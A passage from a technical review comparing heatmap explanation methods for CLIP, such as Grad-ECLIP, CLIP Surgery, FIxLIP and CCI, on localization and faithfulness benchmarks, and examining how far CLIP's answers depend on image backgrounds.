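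The results are also directional, since a word can affect a patch's heat differently from how the patch affects the word's. However, the method explains the heatmap, not the similarity score, so any fault in the map also affects the results. With Grad-ECLIP, for example, the effects describe a network whose last layer has one attention head instead of twelve.

### Word fragments and groups larger than pairs

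When the text encoder splits a term into fragments, the pairs can become meaningless. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "saddle embolus", a kind of blood clot, which becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP may then hide "dle" while showing "sad". The paper's version, ParseFIxLIP, uses a grammar parser to group related words and hides or shows each group as a whole.

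Grouping the caption fragments into phrases raised the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79 on captions of fewer than ten words, a small gain compared with the variation between images. On captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped fragments did slightly better. Grouping improved the fit on long captions, but the measure of fit penalizes formulas with many terms, which favors grouping. Grouping also hides differences within a phrase such as "left kidney", so the explanation doesn't show which word matched the image.

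Some matches depend on more than one patch and one word. CLIP might respond to a red cube only when "red" and "cube" appear together, which is an interaction between a patch and two words. FIxLIP has no term for three-way interactions, so it has to spread the effect over pairs and individual patches and words. Moeller and colleagues' method can include the effect, but only because the token for "cube" may already contain information about "red", so the table doesn't show that both words were necessary.

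Adding triples would make FIxLIP require far more computation. The 226 tokens in the ViT-B/16 example form about 1.9 million triples, 75 times the number of pairs. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of scores needed by training decision trees to predict them, then calculating the trees' interactions exactly. One of their explanations of SigLIP-2 used only 2,048 model calls. The trees' predictions can be wrong, and the usual correction becomes much noisier for larger groups. For Shapley interactions, which are closely related to Banzhaf interactions, the upper limit on the correction's variance is multiplied by the number of players each time the group size grows by one, as from pairs to triples. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, but even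 ViT-B/32 has 49 patches.

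## How the methods compare on localization and on faithfulness

Two teams have published results that cover most of the heatmap methods for CLIP. CLIP Surgery comes first in its developers' comparison, which measures how well the heat matches the named object. Grad-ECLIP comes first on most measures in its developers' comparison, which also tests whether the hottest pixels matter to CLIP's output.

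### Matching the object's outline

Li and colleagues ran eight methods on the same images with the same text templates. The figures are in %:

| Method | mIoU, VOC 2012, ResNet-50 | mIoU, VOC 2012, ViT-B/16 | mSC, VOC 2012, ViT-B/16 | mIoU, COCO 2017, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw patch-text map | 17.78 | 17.36 | −19.86 | 9.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.93 | 17.90 | −14.51 | 9.89 |
| gScoreCAM | 48.53 | 11.33 | 1.59 | 13.59 |
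| GAME | – | 30.64 | 6.76 | 18.33 |
| Partial LRP | – | 31.73 | 8.88 | 21.06 |
| Reversed map (RCLIP) | 41.17 | 37.36 | 18.51 | 26.12 |
| ECLIP | 50.04 | 48.46 | 28.83 | 24.67 |
| CLIP Surgery | 53.85 | 55.78 | 41.64 | 35.23 |

With ViT-B/16, simply reversing the raw map beats every method that uses gradients, on all four datasets in the comparison.

gScoreCAM nearly matches ECLIP on VOC 2012 with ResNet-50, then collapses with ViT-B/16. Its mIoU there is even lower than the raw map's, although its mSC is much higher. Marking the whole image as the object would score about 17% on VOC 2012, and a cut-off of zero normally allows this. gScoreCAM clips negative heat to zero, so its maps may have been exactly zero on much of the object, where no positive cut-off could reach.

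How the methods compare on ResNets also depends on the measure. On COCO with ResNet-50, gScoreCAM's mIoU is 12.98%, slightly below Grad-CAM's 13.11%. Chen and colleagues, who developed gScoreCAM, had found that it produced nearly twice as many correct boxes as Grad-CAM on COCO with a larger ResNet.

### Hottest point or covered area

Zhao and colleagues compared methods on ViT-B/16 for both localization and faithfulness. The pointing game and mask IoU use ImageNet-S. The next three columns use ImageNet accuracy, with the true class name as the text. The last column uses whole COCO captions and shows how often CLIP ranks the right image first.

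| Method | Pointing game (%) | Mask IoU (%) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | IMD, ImageNet | IMD, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 12.19 | 0.13 | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.45 | 12.51 | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 |
| M2IB | 26.40 | 14.74 | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 |
| GAME | 47.06 | 8.90 | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 |
| MaskCLIP | 40.41 | 24.81 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
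| CLIP Surgery | 57.59 | 34.71 | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 88.99 | 28.69 | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 |

On ImageNet, the pointing game, which measures localization, and IMD, which measures faithfulness, rank the methods in the same order except that GAME and MaskCLIP swap places. Mask IoU gives a different order, with CLIP Surgery first and GAME near the bottom. The rankings on ImageNet therefore differ mainly by whether a measure depends on the pixels with the highest saliency, as the pointing game and IMD do, or on how much of the object is highlighted, as mask IoU does.

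GAME puts 44% of its heat inside the object, compared with 40% for CLIP Surgery, but its mask IoU is only about a quarter of CLIP Surgery's. GAME's heat is concentrated in a few sharp peaks, while CLIP Surgery spreads heat over the whole object.

To see why this matters, suppose a dog covers 50 patches and CLIP recognizes it mainly by the 10 patches on its head. One map gives the whole dog the same heat, and another peaks on the head. Both give the background zero:

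| | Even map | Peaked map |
|---|---|---|
| Heat on the head | 1 | 1 |
| Heat on the body | 1 | 0.4 |
| IoU with the dog at a cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Head patches among the first 10 removed | 2 on average | 10 |

The even map fits the outline perfectly but gives no useful order for deletion. After ten removals, most of the head is still visible and CLIP can still recognize the dog. Zhao and colleagues explain CLIP Surgery's weak deletion result this way.

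Insertion penalizes evenly spread heat less than deletion does. CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP score almost the same on ImageNet insertion, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.374). With an even map, the first patches revealed come from all over the dog, which may be enough for CLIP to recognize it.

Captions are harder for CLIP Surgery. On COCO, its deletion score of 0.179 is worse than raw attention's 0.171, although raw attention ignores the text. A caption usually names several objects, and Li and colleagues' own caption maps left many of them dark.

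### Cut-offs and centred objects

CLIP Surgery's IoU with ViT-B/16 is 62.41% on ImageNet-S50 in the CLIP Surgery paper and 34.71% on ImageNet-S in the Grad-ECLIP paper. ImageNet-S has 919 classes instead of 50, but much of the gap probably comes from the cut-off used to binarize the saliency maps. Raw attention scores only 0.13% in the Grad-ECLIP paper. It could have scored far higher if Zhao and colleagues had fitted the cut-off to each ground-truth mask, since the cut-off could then have been low enough to mark the whole image.

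Fitting a cut-off to each image requires the object's true location, which a user looking for an unknown object doesn't have. A fixed cut-off avoids this problem but penalizes maps in which one spot has an extreme value.

This may explain the gap between LeGrad and the decomposition of the class token, a gap that is also large with ViT-L/14. Bousselham and colleagues measured 47.7% for LeGrad and 21.7% for the decomposition on OpenImages V7. But when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, average accuracy on ImageNet fell to almost the same level with both methods (15.2% for LeGrad and 16.1% for the decomposition).

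The choice of test images also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues found that a blob in the centre of every image did better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet-v2. ImageNet-S may have a similar problem. The raw maps of all five CLIP models score close to 28% IoU on ImageNet-S50, which suggests that objects cover about 28% of the image. If the full dataset is similar, a randomly placed peak would land on the object in about 28% of pointing game trials, a higher rate than raw attention, Grad-CAM or M2IB achieves.

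### What a negative IMD means

Zhao and colleagues change only half of the pixels in each test, so their deletion images keep at least half of the original, while their insertion images show at most half. As a result, even a random order tends to score below zero on insertion minus deletion. For example, suppose CLIP is right 60% of the time with a random three quarters of the pixels visible and 10% of the time with a random quarter. After a quarter of the pixels have changed, insertion minus deletion is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50.

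A negative IMD in these results therefore doesn't mean that a map is worse than chance. CLIP Surgery, at −0.037 on COCO, ranks pixels less usefully than Grad-ECLIP, but we would need the score of a random order to know whether its ranking is useful at all. Baniecki and colleagues, who developed FIxLIP, avoid this problem by running both curves from the complete input to an empty one, so that a random order scores zero.

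Bousselham and colleagues remove pixels from the full image twice, once hottest first and once coolest first. A random order would give the same accuracy both times. With OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14 and the predicted class as the text, average accuracy for Grad-CAM was 57.5% when the hottest pixels were removed first and 40.1% when the coolest were removed first, so it had ranked the pixels roughly backwards. GAME ranked them in a useful order, with accuracies of 29.2% and 58.0%, respectively.

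### Masked images and the choice of text

All of these tests assume that CLIP's response to a damaged image is informative about its response to the original. Baniecki and colleagues point out that heavy masking makes images unrecognizable and captions ambiguous. In their results, the better setting for FIxLIP depended on how much of the input was masked, which a single average over the whole curve hides. FIxLIP with p = 0.7, which learns mostly from lightly masked inputs, did better while less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did better once more than half was missing.

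One remedy is to change only a limited part of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which studies multimodal language models rather than CLIP, reports the effects of changing 10%, 20% and 30% of the image, in order to measure the top-ranked regions before large masks dominate the result.

The scores also depend on the text used to draw the map. The ImageNet scores in the table come from maps for the true class, even when CLIP predicted another. Such a map can highlight evidence that CLIP's prediction did not reflect, and showing CLIP only that region may then correct the prediction. When Zhao and colleagues used CLIP's predicted class instead, Grad-ECLIP's IMD fell from 0.137 to 0.113, CLIP Surgery's from 0.070 to 0.051 and GAME's from 0.025 to −0.007, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

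M2IB's IMD barely changed (−0.028 and −0.029). This could mean that its maps depend little on the class name, which would fit Zhu and colleagues' example of a map that stayed on a cat's face when the text named a dog.

### Results from other teams

Developers usually report that their own method performs best. Wang and colleagues found that their method, M2IB, beat GAME on all three of their image tests with photographs, but Zhao and colleagues rank it below GAME on both IMD tests. The two papers use different tests and different versions of CLIP, so both results can be correct.

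Even within one paper, the ranking can depend on the kind of image. Wang and colleagues also tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on chest X-rays. On photographs, RISE nearly matched M2IB's small drop in score, but on X-rays its drop was the largest of the six methods (3.94%, against 0.55% for M2IB). When they compared the maps with boxes around the abnormalities, M2IB led with an IoU of 22.6%, about one point ahead of GAME and a plain gradient map.

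*Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* extends Grad-ECLIP and reports a 17.2% lower deletion score and a 21.5% higher insertion score than the original method. Some of the baselines should be treated with caution. For example, one set of COCO scores listed for Grad-ECLIP matches, to three decimals, Zhao and colleagues' text results for a weaker version of the method that omits the spatial weight.

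A comparison is more informative when the team has no stake in the methods being compared. *Less is More* (2025) introduces a search method called LiMA, but its baselines include both Grad-ECLIP and RISE. The test used CLIP's ViT-L and 5,000 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. The last measure, μFidelity, is the correlation between the heat of regions and the drop in score when they are hidden:

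| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | μFidelity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.356 | 0.088 | 1.50 |
| RISE | 0.162 | 0.535 | 0.324 | 2.04 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.478 | 0.321 | 0.05 |
| LiMA | 0.093 | 0.744 | 0.333 | 8.77 |

Grad-ECLIP has the best deletion score and RISE has the best insertion score. Subtracting deletion from insertion puts RISE slightly ahead, at 0.373 against 0.341. This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues found that RISE gave poor boxes on COCO. Zhao and colleagues also judged from example maps that RISE was the worst at explaining CLIP, but they left it out of their measurements because it requires so much computation. These results are better evidence than the pointing game that a map can locate objects poorly and still highlight regions that affect the score.

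LiMA's top scores on insertion and deletion are less surprising, because it optimizes these metrics almost directly. It divides the image into 49 regions and searches for an order in which the regions revealed so far match the text well and the remaining ones match it poorly. Still, its scores show that much better orders exist than those Grad-ECLIP and RISE find.

Baniecki and colleagues' composite images provide another outside test of Grad-ECLIP. With one named object, its lead over GAME was small compared with the variation between images (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12). With two objects, the methods scored 0.45 and 0.43, and with three, both scored 0.33. Grad-ECLIP's advantage therefore seems to depend on having one clear target.

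### Checking that a map depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing without reflecting anything the model has learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines a bird whether or not the classifier can recognize birds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposes testing for this by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and recomputing the map. One version of the test randomizes the layers cumulatively, and another randomizes each layer separately. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on the replaced weights.

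For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. The product of the gradient and the input is less sensitive to the weights, because the input stays the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes an example in which the outline of a bird remains visible in such a map even after the weights are randomized. It treats passing this randomization check as a bare minimum. A method that passes may still highlight the wrong regions.

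The result also depends on how we compare the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to an image classifier and found the maps more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

M2IB appears to be the only CLIP method whose developers report this check. Wang and colleagues randomized CLIP from the last layer to the first and showed examples of the maps changing, but did not measure the change. The largest effect seemed to come from randomizing layer 9, where M2IB adds its noise, and the layers before it. It is therefore unclear how much the maps depend on the last three layers, which also help to compute the score.

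Two experiments on other methods come close to such a check, and their results are not reassuring. SCLIP's segmentation was almost as good when a random matrix replaced the last layer's learned query and key matrices, so it evidently depends little on what CLIP learned in them. Grad-ECLIP draws clear maps of the named object, even though Cui and Fan found that CLIP can barely classify images with the single attention head the method uses. Neither experiment randomized the whole model, so the maps could still depend heavily on the other layers.

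### Stability under small changes to the image

If an image changes slightly and CLIP's output stays nearly the same, we expect the heatmap to stay nearly the same too. *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco, tested this for nine methods on ViT-B/16, using 5,285 images of animals and vehicles. Calixto shifted the pixels' colour values by 4 to 32 steps out of 255, in the direction that raised the image's score with its text.

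Grad-ECLIP best preserved the ranking of its pixels. The rank correlation between its maps before and after the shift was 0.655 for the smallest shift and 0.615 for the largest, which was eight times as large. The correlation fell from 0.636 to 0.588 for CLIP Surgery and from 0.605 to 0.538 for M2IB. Most of the disruption therefore occurred at the smallest shift.

Different methods won on other measures. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical maps. At the smallest shift, raw attention scored highest at 0.877, while Grad-ECLIP scored only 0.56. Calixto warns that a map can be stable because it fails to respond to the input. A map that was the same for every image would get a perfect score, and raw attention doesn't use the text at all.

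For every method, few of the 100 hottest pixels stayed in the top 100 after a shift. At the smallest shift, Grad-ECLIP and attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, kept about 19. CLIP Surgery kept 13 or 14, perhaps because small changes easily reorder pixels with nearly equal heat.

Some of these changes may be correct, since the images were altered to match the text better. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help separate real changes in the evidence CLIP uses from instability in the maps.

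RISE came last on all three measures, but its results look suspicious. Its rank correlation was below 0.01, and the overlap between its hottest pixels was 0.002 at every shift, the same as for two random sets of 100 pixels from a 224 × 224 image. The thesis may have used too few masks or a faulty implementation. RISE draws random masks, so some variation between runs is normal, but purely random maps could not have done as well on insertion as RISE did in *Less is More*.

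## Is heat on the background an error or a true report?

A saliency map that highlights the background fails to mark the named object, but it may still correctly show which regions raised CLIP's score. Whether it does can vary between photographs.

### Three views of the inverted map

In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues call the inverted map erroneous because it contradicts human understanding. In the CLIP Surgery paper, they expect CLIP's maps to highlight the object because class activation maps do so in ordinary classifiers, which also train without location labels. But the heat in a class activation map adds up to the class score, unlike the heat in a patch-text map, so class activation maps are weak evidence of how patch-text maps should look.

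Both papers also infer from the maps that CLIP itself prefers the background. Zhao and colleagues reject this kind of inference because a similarity map can highlight features that the prediction doesn't use. In the deletion test by Moeller and colleagues, ranking parts of the image by the raw maps did worse than ranking them randomly, so on average the maps misidentify which parts affect the score as well as where the object is.

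A third view is that CLIP relies on context, because a lawn makes "dog" a better guess than "whale". *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) describes over-reliance on backgrounds as a weakness of CLIP. In one of its examples, CLIP recognizes a water ouzel, a bird that lives beside streams, by the water around it. A saliency method that always highlights the object would hide this reliance on the background.

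The second and third views are compatible, because CLIP can depend on the background even when the patch-text map is wrong about which parts of the image matter and how much.

### How much backgrounds affect CLIP's answers

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to measure this dependence. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the two backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate. They dropped animals for which accuracy differed by 5 points or less between the two. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones.

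The model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. These drops exaggerate the effect, because Wang and colleagues used the same model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M dataset, to choose the backgrounds. The other models give a fairer picture (accuracy in %):

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
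|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, DFN-5B | 88.55 | 79.13 | 9.42 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data, such as DFN-5B, lose less accuracy. Adding more unfiltered data doesn't reliably help.

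Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet labels also do worse on the hard photographs, although nobody chose the photographs to be hard for them. These classifiers may use backgrounds too, or the photographs may be harder for other reasons, such as the animal's pose or size. Not all of the drop can therefore count as evidence of reliance on the background.

Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can create such reliance. Their simplified model has two classes, one object feature and one background feature, and the background agrees with the class in almost every training example. Suppose the object feature averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the background feature averages 2 or −2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a large training set, their formulas imply an accuracy of about 99% when background and class agree, and at most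 31% when they conflict.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes, each with a typical background colour that appeared in 80% of its training images. CLIP's contrastive loss gave no more protection against relying on this false clue than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the background colour.

Waterbirds comes closer to a controlled experiment because it pastes the same birds onto different backgrounds. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on it (accuracy in %):

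| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

The wrong background lowers CLIP's accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. But CLIP still classifies most birds correctly when the background suggests the other class, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it prefers the background. Removing the attention heads that respond to places also improved accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, so at least part of the background's effect comes through those heads.

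The pasted images look artificial. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes two alternatives. CounterAnimal uses natural photographs, and ImageNet-D uses an image generator to blend objects into unlikely scenes, such as plates in a swimming pool.

CLIP does better in other tests. Dreyer and colleagues found it more robust to misleading visual clues than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models were more robust still. CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers when a class name had several meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained writing. Their test included 50 known artefacts of specific datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues selected photographs on which CLIP fails. The choice of images probably explains much of the disagreement.

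### Masking groups of similar patches

These benchmarks show that backgrounds matter across many images. To find out what mattered in one image, Agarwal and colleagues developed Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), which works as follows:

1. Sort the image's patch tokens into seven clusters with similar vectors.
2. For one cluster, set the attention paid to its patches to zero.
3. Recompute the image-text score and record the drop.
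4. Repeat this for every cluster and divide each drop by the sum of all the drops.

If hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.06, the grass by 0.03 and the sky by 0.01, dividing each drop by their sum gives heats of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Unlike a patch-text map, CCI measures a change in CLIP's actual score. The published formula can still fail when hiding a region raises the score. With drops of 0.02 for the dog and −0.03 for the grass, the sum is −0.01, and dividing by it inverts the map, giving the dog a heat of −2 and the grass a heat of 3.

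In the main text of *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal and colleagues apply the masking in every layer, but the supplement limits it to the last transformer block, which makes the method faster. By that block, the grass tokens may already carry content about the dog, which the map would credit to the grass. Masking in every layer prevents other tokens from picking up the dog's content.

On the deletion and insertion tests that Zhao and colleagues used, CCI does better than every method it was compared with. The figures are for ViT-B/16, with the correct class name or caption as the text:

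| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion (lower is better) | COCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

On ImageNet, the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.237 for CCI and 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP. On COCO, where the test is to find the right image for a caption, the difference is 0.116 for CCI and 0.033 for Grad-ECLIP. The deletion scores barely changed when Agarwal and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 3 to 10.

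CCI has only seven levels of heat before the map is enlarged, yet it has the best deletion scores. The uniform heat that Zhao and colleagues blamed for CLIP Surgery's weak scores may therefore lower scores less than they thought, provided that the right regions rank first.

The supplement also reports a study in which 41 participants chose which of four maps best highlighted the features that distinguish the target class. They preferred CCI over Grad-ECLIP, MaskCLIP and Grad-CAM in 91.2% of comparisons. This is good evidence that CCI's maps look sensible to people. But participants couldn't know what had affected CLIP's score, so their preference doesn't show whether the maps are faithful.

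### Background errors and look-alike classes

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes by cause. For each misclassified image, they drew the map for the class CLIP had wrongly chosen and compared it with foreground and background masks from GroundedSAM, which outlines objects named in a text. If the heat overlapped more with the background, they attributed the mistake to the background. Otherwise, they gave GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two classes look alike.

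By this count, the background caused 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, caused 46.6% and 60.4%.

CLIP got 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each set. On these figures, the background explains only about a tenth of the gap in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal mostly measures other differences between the photographs. For example, the flamingos in the two sets tend to have different poses.

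This is a fair warning about CounterAnimal, but the sorting method probably understates the role of the background. A small contribution from the background can decide between two similar animals even when nearly all the heat is on the animal itself:

| Contribution to the score | "Polar bear" | "Brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.02 |

When a polar bear is shown on snow, CLIP scores "polar bear" at 0.22 and "brown bear" at 0.19. If the background is changed to grass, "brown bear" scores higher, at 0.21 to 0.20. The map for "brown bear" then shows 0.19 on the animal and only 0.02 on the grass, so the method would record a confusion between similar classes, even though putting the snow back would correct the answer.

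The masks also include other prominent objects in the foreground, such as a bucket beside the animal. Errors caused by these objects are context errors too, but they aren't counted in the background's share.

### COVAR and newer models

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR (Controlled Variants) to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They then made 11 more versions of each of the 33,000 resulting images by changing the scale, viewpoint, orientation or framing, for a total of 396,000 images.

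New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.78 points. Some classes hardly changed, while others lost more than 50 points. The benchmark covers 18 CLIP-style models, including DFN-5B and SigLIP 2. In this selection, the background columns give the percentage of errors that CCI attributed to the background:

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors | Accuracy, smaller objects | Background errors |
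|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| DataComp ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 25.6 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | 63.3 | 25.3 | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

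The newer models are more accurate, but the background's share of their errors isn't consistently smaller. With new backgrounds, background errors affect about 7.5% of all images for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 5.5% for the DFN-5B model and 9.3% for the larger SigLIP 2 model.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. That holds for the DataComp models, but with new backgrounds OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has a slightly higher share of background errors than its ViT-B/32. The rise for smaller objects is also hard to interpret, because shrinking the object enlarges the background, and heat is more likely to fall on a larger area.

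COVAR is further evidence that the sorting method misses some of the background's influence. Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background in the first 33,000 images, and participants in their study rated the edited objects 4.86 out of 5 on average for preservation. Accuracy fell by almost 24 points, yet the method attributes errors to the background in only 7.5% of the images. Some of the remaining loss may come from the artificial look of the pictures, but some probably comes from the background changing the outcome of close decisions.

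The wrong answers fit this reading. On railway tracks, the most frequent predictions included "bullet train" and "freight car", although neither is among COVAR's 33 classes.

### Parts that CLIP reports when they are missing

When the text names a part of an object, the context can also be the rest of that object. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, study classifiers that use CLIP to score an image for concepts such as "beak" or "wing", then predict the class from those scores. The scores are meant to explain the prediction by showing which parts CLIP detected in the image.

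They compared images of a class with the part visible, images of the same class without it, and images of another class that lacks the part. The table gives the average CLIP scores, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Dataset | Part visible | Part not visible, same class | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
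| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

CLIP's score for a part evidently depends much more on the kind of object than on whether the part is visible. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, images without the part scored higher than images with it. Kazmierczak and colleagues caution that the images without the part include more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. Even so, a heatmap for "beak" that covers the bird's whole body may accurately show what the score depends on.

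Their remedy, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), splits the score into an object part and a context part. It starts from the decomposition by patch, layer and attention head, and smooths out isolated spikes. It then gives each head a weight

w = average of (1 − e^(−α · IoU))

where IoU measures how well the head's map matches human-drawn masks of the concept, and α is a setting. With α = 2, a head with an IoU of 0.5 on every image gets a weight of 0.63, and one with an IoU of 0.1 gets 0.18. The object part of the score is w times the head's contribution, and the context part is the remaining 1 − w.

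The separation is only partial because a well-localized head can still put some heat on the background, and CHILI counts most of that heat as object evidence. When used to detect whether a concept was visible, the object part of the map had areas under the ROC curve between 0.533 and 0.596, compared with 0.485 to 0.550 for the undivided map. Guessing would give 0.5.

Classifiers built on the object part alone were slightly less accurate, by 0.15 points on birds, 0.33 on monuments and 0.75 on ImageNet. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the losses on monuments and ImageNet to useful context the method discards. CHILI's heatmaps explain this new object score, not CLIP's original score.

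### Testing a single map

A reader with a mask of the object can check a map by scoring several versions of the image with the same text. Suppose a dog and a lawn each fill half of a photograph, and the map for "dog" has an average heat of 0.2 on the dog and 0.8 on the lawn. The table shows invented scores for two cases:

| Image given to CLIP | Background heat is false | Background heat is true |
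|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Dog hidden | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Lawn hidden | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Dog and lawn hidden | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Dog pasted onto another lawn | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Dog pasted onto a beach | 0.27 | 0.20 |

In the false case, hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.11 and hiding the lawn lowers it by 0.01. The lawn accounts for about 8% of the two drops combined but has 80% of the heat. In the true case, the drops are 0.03 for the dog and 0.09 for the lawn. The lawn then accounts for 75%, so the map is about right, although it would match the dog's outline poorly.

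Pasting the dog onto other backgrounds separates the effect of the lawn's content from the effect of editing the image. In the true-report case, moving the dog to another lawn lowers the similarity score by 0.01, which is the effect of cutting and pasting. Moving it to a beach lowers the score by 0.08, so about 0.07 of that drop is due to losing the grass. Using several different backgrounds is better than using one, because the content of a new background can also affect the score.

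When the object and the background differ in size, the average heat of each should be compared with its score change per patch, because a large background can have a big total effect even if each of its patches matters little.

Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, define a similar ratio, the background influence ratio:

background effect / (object effect + background effect)

The method measures a region's effect as the change in a model's probabilities for all classes when that region is hidden. It was tested on InternVL2 and LLaVA, which combine an image encoder with a language model, but not on CLIP's image-text score. Its foreground comes from a search for a small region that preserves the model's prediction, not from a person outlining the object. If a model recognizes boats by the water, the water can therefore end up in the foreground. Judging whether heat on the background is an error requires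 a mask from a person or a separate segmentation model.

### How hiding regions can mislead

Either the object or the background can be enough on its own to keep the similarity score high. Suppose the original image scores 0.28, hiding either region alone gives 0.27, and hiding both gives 0.16. Each region seems to contribute only 0.01, although together they contribute 0.12. This is why the test includes an image with both regions hidden.

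The shape of the hidden region can reveal what it covers. A grey patch in the exact outline of a dog may still look like a dog to CLIP, which makes the dog seem less important than it is. Covering the dog with a rectangle avoids this but also hides some of the lawn.

The result also depends on what fills the hidden region, so a conclusion is safer if it holds for several fillers, such as black patches, noise and blur. Scoring the altered images against unrelated texts helps too. If hiding the lawn lowers the score for "dog" by 0.09 and the score for "piano" by 0.08, most of the drop for "dog" probably comes from the image looking strange rather than from a link between lawns and dogs.

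Blocking attention inside the network, as CCI does, avoids unnatural pixels but can credit the wrong region if other tokens already carry information from the blocked region. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes inside the network, by changing the activations of vision transformers. Each of these interventions can bias the result, so agreement between two different kinds is more convincing than a precise result from one.

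### Which fixes could hide real reliance

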